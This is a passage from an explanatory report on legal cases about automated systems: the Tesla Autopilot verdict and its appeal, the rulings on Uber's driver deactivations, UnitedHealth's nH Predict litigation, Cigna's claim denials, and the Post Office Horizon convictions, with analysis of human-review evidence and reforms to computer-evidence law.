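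The recovered data showed that the car had detected the stop sign, the line on the road, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The plaintiffs said the radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, a distance the car would cover in nearly 4 seconds at 62 miles an hour. Yet the car did not brake or give McGee an audible warning. Tesla said the detection of the Tahoe came from "shadow mode", software that ran in the background to collect data for future features and had no connection to the brakes or steering. If so, the data prove that the car's sensors could detect the hazard, but not that Tesla had a reliable way to act on it in 2019.

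Tesla admitted that it had held the snapshot all along, and called its failure to find it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. The plaintiffs accused it of trying to delete the file from its servers, steering the police away from it and later trying to overwrite the car's copy. *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car* (Bolado, 2025) reports that one of their experts repeated the deletion accusation to the jury. The car's copy had been marked for deletion, but this is weak evidence of a cover-up because Autopilot computers at the time routinely marked their own copy for deletion after uploading it, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*.

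### Spoliation and what a court can do about it

Spoliation is the loss, destruction or concealment of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve for a lawsuit. In American federal courts, Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the penalties. If a party disobeys an order to hand over evidence, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved, bar some of the party's arguments or enter judgment against it without a trial. If electronic evidence is permanently lost, the judge can tell jurors to presume that it was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only after finding that the party intended to keep it from the other side. This presumption is called an adverse inference. The judge can order lesser measures, such as paying the other side's costs, without finding bad faith.

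In this case the evidence had survived, so the dispute was about late disclosure. The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least to treat the car as defective. She refused because there was not enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or destroyed data, and because the plaintiffs had all the data three months before trial. But she found that Tesla had been negligent, and ordered it to reimburse the costs of obtaining and analysing the snapshot and video.

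That leaves a gap in the incentive to disclose evidence. Tesla had to pay for the search, but no one could prove the search was necessary until the plaintiffs had obtained the computers and found someone able to read them. If the Highway Patrol had thrown the computers away, Tesla's mistaken statement that it had no snapshot might have stood. Under the European Union's new product liability rules, by contrast, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

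A Florida state judge took a harsher view of Tesla in another case six months later. After two people died in a Model 3 near Coral Gables in 2021, their families sued, claiming among other things that a blow to the car's underside had started a battery fire. Tesla's lawyers said they had handed over all the relevant crash-test reports in 2023, but the company produced 8,100 more pages in March 2025 and 123,000 in July. According to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2025), Judge Michael Robinson found on 23 October that Tesla had acted wilfully or with deliberate disregard for court orders. He awarded the families legal costs and warned that further violations could lead to an adverse inference.

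### How $129 million became $243 million

Tesla refused an offer to settle the Key Largo case for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2025 the jury valued the harm at $129 million. The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the breakdown as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. These are compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm. In Florida, a defendant in such a case generally pays only its own percentage, so Tesla's share was:

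0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The other 67%, or $86.43 million, corresponds to McGee's share of the fault. He had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not on trial, so the verdict did not require him to pay it. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. It imposed them on Tesla alone, so they were not divided by fault:

$42.57 million + $200 million = $242.57 million

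More than four-fifths of the judgment therefore depends on a separate finding, not on the 33%. That finding required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Florida courts compare the degree of negligence required to that required for criminal manslaughter.

It is unclear why the jury made that finding. According to Tesla's motion, Bloom ruled during the trial that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Cummings, a witness in the trial, told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she was right, the jury punished Tesla for conduct that Bloom had already found too little evidence to call deliberate.

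### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858).

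Tesla's main argument is that McGee's recklessness was the sole cause of the crash. It had also told Bloom that jurors should never have heard about the missing data, Musk's predictions or other Autopilot crashes. Tesla further argues that, because the jury did not specify which defects it had found, the court must order a new trial if the evidence for even one alleged defect was insufficient. Insufficient evidence on automatic braking could therefore endanger the whole verdict, even if the evidence on driver monitoring was sound.

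Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other business associations warn that carmakers will stop adding safety features if each one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limited government, argues that punitive damages should be unavailable when a company met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else. The last condition would protect almost any developer whose system relies on human supervision, because a supervisor who stops watching will usually bear most of the fault.

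Both briefs also rely on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision about another fatal Autopilot crash. A Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages in that case because Autopilot was state of the art and Tesla had warned against misusing it. Before the trial, Bloom had distinguished *Banner* because the court there did not appear to have evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. Tesla disputes this because the *Banner* plaintiff had already gathered evidence when the court ruled.

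A narrower dispute concerns the cap on punitive damages, which Florida generally sets at three times compensatory damages. If the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it is $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla argues that only its share of the compensatory damages should count, which would make the award too high. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla on this point if the court does not overturn the verdict entirely. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution bars punitive damages greater than its share of the compensatory damages.

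| If the appeals court | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| upholds the judgment | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| applies the threefold cap to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| limits punitive damages to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| strikes out punitive damages | $42.57m | none | $42.57m |
| finds Tesla not liable | none | none | nothing |

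In September the plaintiffs responded that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's defects contributed to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers added that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict, blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal is pending.

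### Gardena, where only the driver faced charges

Eight months after the Key Largo crash, on 29 December 2019, another Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles. It ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. They did not charge Tesla. Riad pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

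The car's data counted against Riad. A Tesla engineer testified at a preliminary hearing that Riad had a hand on the wheel but had not braked in the six minutes before the crash. In the Key Largo case, similar data about McGee's hands was also evidence about Tesla, because the plaintiffs were challenging the design of the monitoring system. Riad's prosecutors did not need to examine that design. They had to prove that his gross negligence caused the deaths, and a contribution from Tesla would not by itself have cleared him.

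A criminal court also cannot divide guilt between a driver and a manufacturer by percentage, as the 33% finding did with liability. It can only convict one or both of them. The victims' families could pursue the division of responsibility only in civil court, where they sued both Riad and Tesla.

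## Uber's drivers and UnitedHealth's patients: proving that a human reviewed the decision

In the Tempe and Key Largo crashes, a camera or a log partly showed what the person in the driver's seat was doing. When software helps to decide who keeps a job or who gets medical care, the human part of the decision may leave no trace beyond a name on a form. Uber told a court in Amsterdam that people, not software, had decided to remove drivers from its app for suspected fraud. A Dutch appeal court rejected that argument in 2023. The American insurer UnitedHealth makes a similar argument in a lawsuit brought by patients whose nursing care it stopped covering. No court has yet ruled on it.

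### What Uber had to prove

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly serious way. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

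Article 22 covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so it does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, even if software did most of the work. Article 15 of the same law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. Scholars disagree about whether that right covers every automated decision or only those that fall under Article 22, according to Metikoš (2023), a researcher at the University of Amsterdam. On the narrower view, a company that adds a human reviewer avoids both the limits on using its software and the duty to explain it, which gives it a reason to add one even if the reviewer changes nothing.

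The drivers' case began in October 2020, when Britain's App Drivers & Couriers Union brought a claim for three drivers from the UK. Another drivers' organisation represented a fourth, from Lisbon. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that in one case, Uber's systems had detected irregular trips that the company associated with fraud.

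Uber said that its Operational Risk team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa used software to detect possible fraud, and that Uber deactivated a driver only if two members of the team agreed (WageIndicator's *March 2021*). The argument was therefore mostly about whether the decisions were "solely" automated, as the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021) explains. The lawyer van Helden (2021) noted in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* that the judges had little case law to guide them.

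On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account that two employees had examined each case and both had to agree. The court concluded that software alone had not made the decisions, so Article 22 did not apply. But a review procedure does not show what the two employees looked at before they ended a particular driver's income.

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in their favour. WageIndicator's *April 2023* and the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describe how Uber still relied on the two reviewers, who worked in Kraków and followed internal protocols. This time the judges asked whether the reviewers had made any real difference, and found their role little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that the reviewers had a genuine influence on the outcome, or made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. Nobody at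 Uber had spoken to the drivers in person before deciding that they were fraudsters, so the reviewers had no explanation from them to weigh against the software's indication of fraud.

The appeal court rejected the same two-person procedure that the other court had accepted, mainly because its judges wanted more proof of what the review involved. Uber could have offered that proof if it had kept the right records, such as a list of the files each reviewer opened, the reviewers' notes and a count of the flagged drivers they had cleared.

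The appeal court also refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber did not comply in time, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023)). In a collective action brought in 2026, the Dutch foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay for each trip and chooses who is offered the work.

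Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, applies a similar test. In the 2023 version of its AI guidance, it says that reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a system's recommendation, must consider all the available data and must not apply recommendations routinely. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision without "meaningful human involvement" now counts as solely automated, even if somebody signed it.

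### nH Predict and the doctors who deny care

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, which is private insurance that provides the benefits of Medicare, the US public health scheme for older people. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it denied him coverage and that he appealed, but denies almost all of the family's account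 of why.

The dispute is about nH Predict, a program built by naviHealth, a company that reviews claims for care after a hospital stay. naviHealth began reviewing claims for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it in May 2020. The program compares a patient with about six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy, and how much function they will regain there. It also estimates how much therapy they will receive, how likely they are to return to hospital, and where similar patients went afterwards.

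The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment. They also point to pressure on staff. Internal documents reportedly set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the program projected, and employees who missed it risked discipline. If naviHealth applied the target to each stay, a 20-day estimate would have left less than five hours' leeway.

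UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a planning tool and that only doctors can refuse care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which relies on statements from company staff, describes two groups of reviewers. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If they cannot establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. These doctors have eight to twelve weeks of training in the work and apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict".

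Even if all of this is true, the program may still influence the decision. UnitedHealth acknowledges that care coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of a patient's stay, although it says they choose the final dates themselves. The program can therefore affect when someone first asks whether a patient should leave, even if a doctor makes the decision. A doctor who doesn't rely on the estimate may still see it, and knowing that a patient was expected to go home on day 17 may make it harder to justify day 30.

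In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept two, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. UnitedHealth's policy documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions about care. The court will decide whether the company kept that promise, not whether Lokken needed more care, so the families must show that people did not make the decisions. UnitedHealth might have broken the promise by letting software deny care, even to a patient who was ready to go home, but might not have broken it if a doctor wrongly denied care.

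### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

UnitedHealth holds almost all the evidence about who made the decisions. The company proposed to limit the first stage to documents on whether nH Predict had replaced its doctors in the named patients' cases, and then ask for a ruling. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and on 9 March 2026 she ruled on seven categories of evidence the families had requested. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) divides them as follows.

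| Category | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A. Policies and procedures | Policies and training for claims at skilled nursing facilities, from January 2017; all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict | Documents on two other kinds of facility, where it does not use the program; a broad request about compliance with medical standards |
| B. Development of nH Predict | Documents on its design, goals, expected benefits, approval and use; the names of those involved | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
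| C. Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on buying the company to handle these claims, and on projected savings | General figures for value, revenue and profit |
| D. Investigations | Documents on government inquiries into its use of nH Predict or AI for these claims | Internal investigations |
| E. Staff incentives | Records on performance, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors, from November 2017 | Disciplinary records of other naviHealth staff |
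| F. Oversight of AI | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict; the members' names | Nothing in this category |
| G. People behind the denials | Names and contact details of the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class; the names of those who trained staff to use nH Predict | The names of the rest, who number in the thousands |

Category E, which covers records of care coordinators' targets, may prove the most useful. Coordinators decide which cases reach a doctor, so a target that penalized them for long stays could lead to more referrals and more denials even if no one instructed the doctors. UnitedHealth argued that the targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care, but Elkins held that the records were directly relevant.

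Her refusal to order the source code and data makes sense in a case about a contractual promise. It will also make it hard for the families to measure how often nH Predict was wrong. None of the seven categories specifically covers the time that medical directors spent on each case, but the families may be able to calculate an upper limit. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce the number of notices it issued telling patients that their coverage was ending. If the families can also establish how many hours the medical directors worked, they can divide the hours by the notices to get the maximum average time that the doctors could have spent on each denial.

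Elkins let the families seek evidence from as far back as 2017, before UnitedHealth used the program, to look for changes. She cited an October 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and its program, nH Predict, in 2019. The timing suggests that the program may have increased denials, but UnitedHealth adopted both at once, so the rise could as easily have come from the contractor's staff, policies or targets.

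UnitedHealth originally had 21 days to produce the documents. It requested more time because of the volume and complexity of the records, and the judge granted an extension (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim*, 2026). The company later obtained another short extension (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026).

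The families' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that everyone in the proposed class overpaid for insurance, because they would not have paid the same premiums had they known how UnitedHealth would review their claims. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The families objected that the company had raised this defense more than a year too late, but Elkins allowed it on 1 September 2026. She also gave the families' experts until 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026)). Under the timetable set in May, the families had until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected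 members, and the case would be ready for trial in December 2027 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)). Georgetown Law's case tracker lists a further scheduling order on 18 September.

### The alleged 90% error rate

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth reversed about 90% of denials when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients did so. The best-known figure in the case, that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, comes from this allegation. It does not measure the program's errors, because on those figures patients would appeal only 20 of 10,000 denials and win 18, and nobody would have tested the other 9,980.

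The denials that people appeal are not a random sample. Patients are more likely to appeal if their case is strong, or if they have a relative or doctor who can help. Appealed denials are therefore probably wrong more often than the rest, but appeals data cannot show how much more often. A reversal also does not always mean that the first decision was wrong. The patient may have sent in new records, or the insurer may have decided that the case was not worth fighting. Because people do not appeal approvals, appeals data also cannot show how often the program's estimates led to a correct approval.

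Better figures exist for a related kind of decision, whether to approve requests to enter a skilled nursing facility. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined these requests at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024 and published the results in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The table compares the results with the families' allegation and with HEALTH CARE un-covered's figures for all Medicare Advantage requests for advance approval. The last column is the product of the two before it.

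| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% |
| All advance approvals, 2023 | about 12% | over 80% | about 10% |
| Admission to skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |

In June 2024, insurers reversed at least 17% of their refusals to admit someone. If every unchallenged refusal was also wrong, the share that were wrong would be 99%. The appeals are consistent with any figure in between, and even the lowest, about one refusal in six, is bad.

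The contractor naviHealth handled half of these requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% of those that insurers handled themselves. HHS OIG found that insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

These numbers may support the families less than they appear to. UnitedHealth says that its care coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, and that its doctors never relied on it to refuse them. If so, people working without the program made the decisions that insurers overturned so often a year later, and the figures provide little evidence about the software. They still cast doubt on UnitedHealth's other argument, that an individual review by a trained doctor protects patients from wrongful denials.

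### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Review times seem to offer more direct evidence. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system called PxDx, which flags claims whose pairing of procedure and diagnosis is not on Cigna's list.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology and not AI, that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that nobody is denied care, since the review happens after treatment. The last point is true, but patients may still be billed if their insurer won't pay. Patients sued in California, and on 30 October 2026 they asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable set in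 April, the two sides would argue over that request until February 2027 (*Minute Order* (2026)).

A doctor who signs off a list of 50 denials in one minute, without opening any of them, averages 1.2 seconds per claim. Doctors could also reach that average by looking at each claim for about a second, or by reading a few carefully and passing the rest in bulk. In all three cases, they cannot have examined most patients' records. Cigna's best defence is that they did not need to, because spotting a mismatch between two codes takes no medical judgment. That may be right for many claims, but then the software made the decision and the doctor's signature added nothing.

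Short review times are much stronger evidence than long ones. A very short time can disprove a claim of careful review, because nobody can read a medical file in a second. If a log shows that a file was open for ten minutes, the reviewer may still have been doing something else.

### What an override rate proves

An override rate has to be compared with the tool's error rate. Suppose reviewers change 50 of a tool's 10,000 decisions, or 0.5%. If the tool errs in 10% of cases, they caught at most 50 of its 1,000 errors. If it errs in only 0.5%, they may have caught all 50 errors, or they may have missed every one and changed 50 correct decisions.

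A company that cites a low override rate as proof of a good tool is assuming that the tool makes few errors, and a plaintiff who cites the same rate as proof of rubber-stamping is assuming that it makes many. The same problem applies to override rates among officers who approve military targets. A rate of exactly zero over many thousands of decisions is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping, since few tools are that accurate.

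The time reviewers spent on each case can rule out careful review. A record of what their screens displayed shows whether they could have spotted an error, because someone who sees only the tool's conclusion and a button can only agree or guess. An investigator can establish whether reviewers had authority by finding cases in which one of them disagreed with the tool, then checking whether the decision changed and what happened to the reviewer afterwards. Reviewers' targets also matter, because they can make the rate at which reviewers override the tool meaningless. If naviHealth did discipline employees whose patients stayed longer than the program projected, those employees' agreement with the program is not evidence that it was right.

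The most informative check is a blind re-review, in which independent experts decide a random sample of cases again without knowing what the tool or the first reviewer concluded. Suppose the experts take 400 decisions that reviewers left unchanged. They should find about 38 mistakes with the tool that errs in 10% of cases, and none with the more accurate tool and perfect reviewers. But if the more accurate tool's reviewers had missed all 50 errors, the experts would find only two on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none. A sample of this size can therefore expose a bad tool, but it cannot reliably separate good reviewers from useless ones when the tool is seldom wrong. To do that, a company would need a much larger sample, or it could put cases with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

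A re-review of UnitedHealth's denials looks feasible. The company says it offered the families records for a random sample of the proposed class and they never responded. If the 90% figure held for all denials, independent doctors who examined 300 chosen at random would find about 270 mistakes. If they found none, the real rate would very probably be below 1%. Either result would be a proper estimate of how often UnitedHealth wrongly refused care, which the appeal figures are not. The families would still have to prove who made those decisions, and for that they need the medical directors' case files and testimony.

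## The Post Office Horizon cases: when the records themselves are wrong

Britain's Post Office introduced the Horizon software in 1999 to keep its branches' accounts. Horizon recorded sales and payments, and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. It was not an autonomous system, but it belongs among these cases because courts convicted hundreds of people based on its records, which were unreliable. In Key Largo, the argument was mostly about where Tesla's data had gone. In Tempe, investigators could check part of Uber's log against Volvo's data, but the people who ran Post Office branches had little to check Horizon against.

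### From a shortfall to a conviction

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local branches, often inside their own shops. They operated Horizon, which the IT company Fujitsu developed and the Post Office deployed. At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and compared the totals with Horizon's. If the branch held less than Horizon had calculated, the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster to pay the difference.

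Some subpostmasters could neither explain a shortfall nor afford to pay it, but they had to declare their accounts correct before they could go on trading. Anyone who signed knowing the money was not there risked a charge of false accounting, and the missing money looked like theft. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, followed the instructions and watched it double. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped a charge of theft.

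English law allows individuals and companies to bring private prosecutions, and the Post Office brought most of these cases itself. It was therefore the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it controlled access to much of the evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office won more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) counts over 900 wrongful prosecutions, probably because that figure includes cases that other authorities brought.

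Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits the sub-postmasters better than it fits Vasquez, who could have seen the road if she had looked up. The sub-postmasters could see that Horizon's total differed from the cash in the safe, but they often had no way to find out which entry had caused the difference or whether anyone in the branch had made it.

### How the law came to trust the computer

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly at all relevant times, and that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking the record inaccurate because of improper use. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing the requirement. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began. Solicitors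 Journal notes that the Post Office had argued for the change when the Law Commission consulted on it.

The courts then relied on a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. They had long presumed the same of mechanical devices such as traffic lights. In principle, a defendant needs only to produce some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was working. But the evidence of Horizon's faults was in the files of Fujitsu and the Post Office. Defendants could not produce it, so the prosecution did not have to prove that Horizon worked, and an unexplained shortfall became evidence of dishonesty.

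The barrister Paul Marshall blames the change on the mistaken beliefs that users can see most computer errors and that they cause most of them by typing something wrong. A Horizon fault discovered in 2010, the "receipts and payments mismatch", contradicted both. In some circumstances a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but stayed in the Post Office's central accounts, so the branch seemed to balance when it did not. The fault affected about 60 branches. Notes from a meeting of Post Office and Fujitsu staff that year record a warning that the fault could affect court cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing Horizon's figures.

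### What overturned the convictions

The evidence came out through a civil suit that 555 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, brought against the Post Office. The High Court held a separate trial about the software. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry into the scandal, the court examined, among other questions, whether bugs could cause discrepancies in branch accounts and whether anyone could access those accounts remotely.

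On 16 December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not remotely robust, and that its successor also had many faults. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to his judgment, lists the faults and the years in which branches experienced them. Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the older version, some of these insertions looked as if the branch had made them, so an entry under a sub-postmaster's name did not prove that the sub-postmaster had made it.

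Much of the proof came from Fujitsu's "known error log", in which support staff described faults, their symptoms and workarounds. The Post Office had resisted giving the log to the claimants, and defendants in earlier trials had not seen it. Fujitsu also kept audit data that recorded branch transactions in more detail than the reports the Post Office usually relied on, but the Post Office prosecuted many people without obtaining this data.

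In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's. It held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon had made fair trials impossible, and that prosecuting these people at all had been an affront to justice. The court dismissed three other appeals because the cases against those defendants had not depended on Horizon's data.

Hundreds of convictions remained, and many sub-postmasters were unwilling to go back to court. Parliament took the unprecedented step of quashing most of those convictions by statute, in the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. The Act may have cleared some people who did steal, because nobody re-examined the individual cases. The government accepted that risk because, years later, there was often no reliable record to distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

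The Act does not cover Capture, an earlier accounting program that branches installed from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it. Police were still investigating the Horizon scandal in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Post Office had spent over £100 million of public money trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault.

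### Whether to keep the presumption

On 21 January 2025, the government opened a 12-week call for evidence on the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* gives the main argument for caution, which is that computer evidence is part of many prosecutions, especially for fraud and sexual offences, and cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. It suggests that the law might treat evidence generated by software differently from a text message, which a computer only stores and passes on.

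The ministry also argues that the Post Office's deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence caused the wrongful convictions, and that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. This argument has some merit. Fujitsu employees signed statements for some trials saying that Horizon was working properly, so a return to section 69 might only have produced more such statements. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argue in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that section 69 and the presumption are both out of date.

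But the presumption made the failure to disclose far more damaging. If the Post Office had been obliged to prove that Horizon was reliable, its silence about known faults would have weakened its own case instead of the defendant's. A duty to prove reliability also makes a named person answerable if the proof turns out to be false, which tracing requires.

Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), from Parliament's official record, covers an attempt to restore section 69. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed the amendment on 11 February 2026 with the support of the legal reform charity JUSTICE, and said that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. She withdrew it after the minister, Baroness Levitt, hinted at a compromise, and brought back a revised version on 10 March. Levitt called that version "extremely important", but Hansard lists no vote on it.

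Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, left a meeting with Levitt believing she wanted to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases, instead of a statute. He cited her account of stricter laws abroad, also in Hansard. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered. Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts rely on their output, and India sets a strict statutory procedure for authenticating digital evidence. Arbuthnot observed that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. This counters the fear that stricter rules would paralyse the courts, although it does not show that courts in those countries convict fewer innocent people.

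In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, the rules could make prosecutors give notice and disclose known faults, but they could not abolish the presumption. In September 2026 the online copy of the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) still described the call for evidence as closed, with no outcome, and the Starmer government that issued it had left office.

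A narrower reform would meet most of the objections on both sides. It could require the prosecutor to disclose the known faults, the audit data and a list of everyone able to change the records when a prosecution depends on a figure that software calculated and the defendant disputes that figure. Prosecutors would not have to prove routine functions, such as a phone's ability to store a text message. The Post Office, unlike the sub-postmasters, could have obtained all the required material from its own supplier.

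### The American proposal, Rule 707

In the United States, a committee of judges and lawyers has been considering a related problem. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that calls an expert witness to show that the expert's methods are reliable. But someone who only ran a facial recognition program could present its result in court without understanding how the program works, and it is not clear that Rule 702 would apply.

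The committee published a draft Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would apply the standard for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The party offering the evidence would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the machine applied those methods reliably to the case. That party would bear the burden from the start, whereas in England it falls on the prosecutor only after the defendant has found evidence of a fault.

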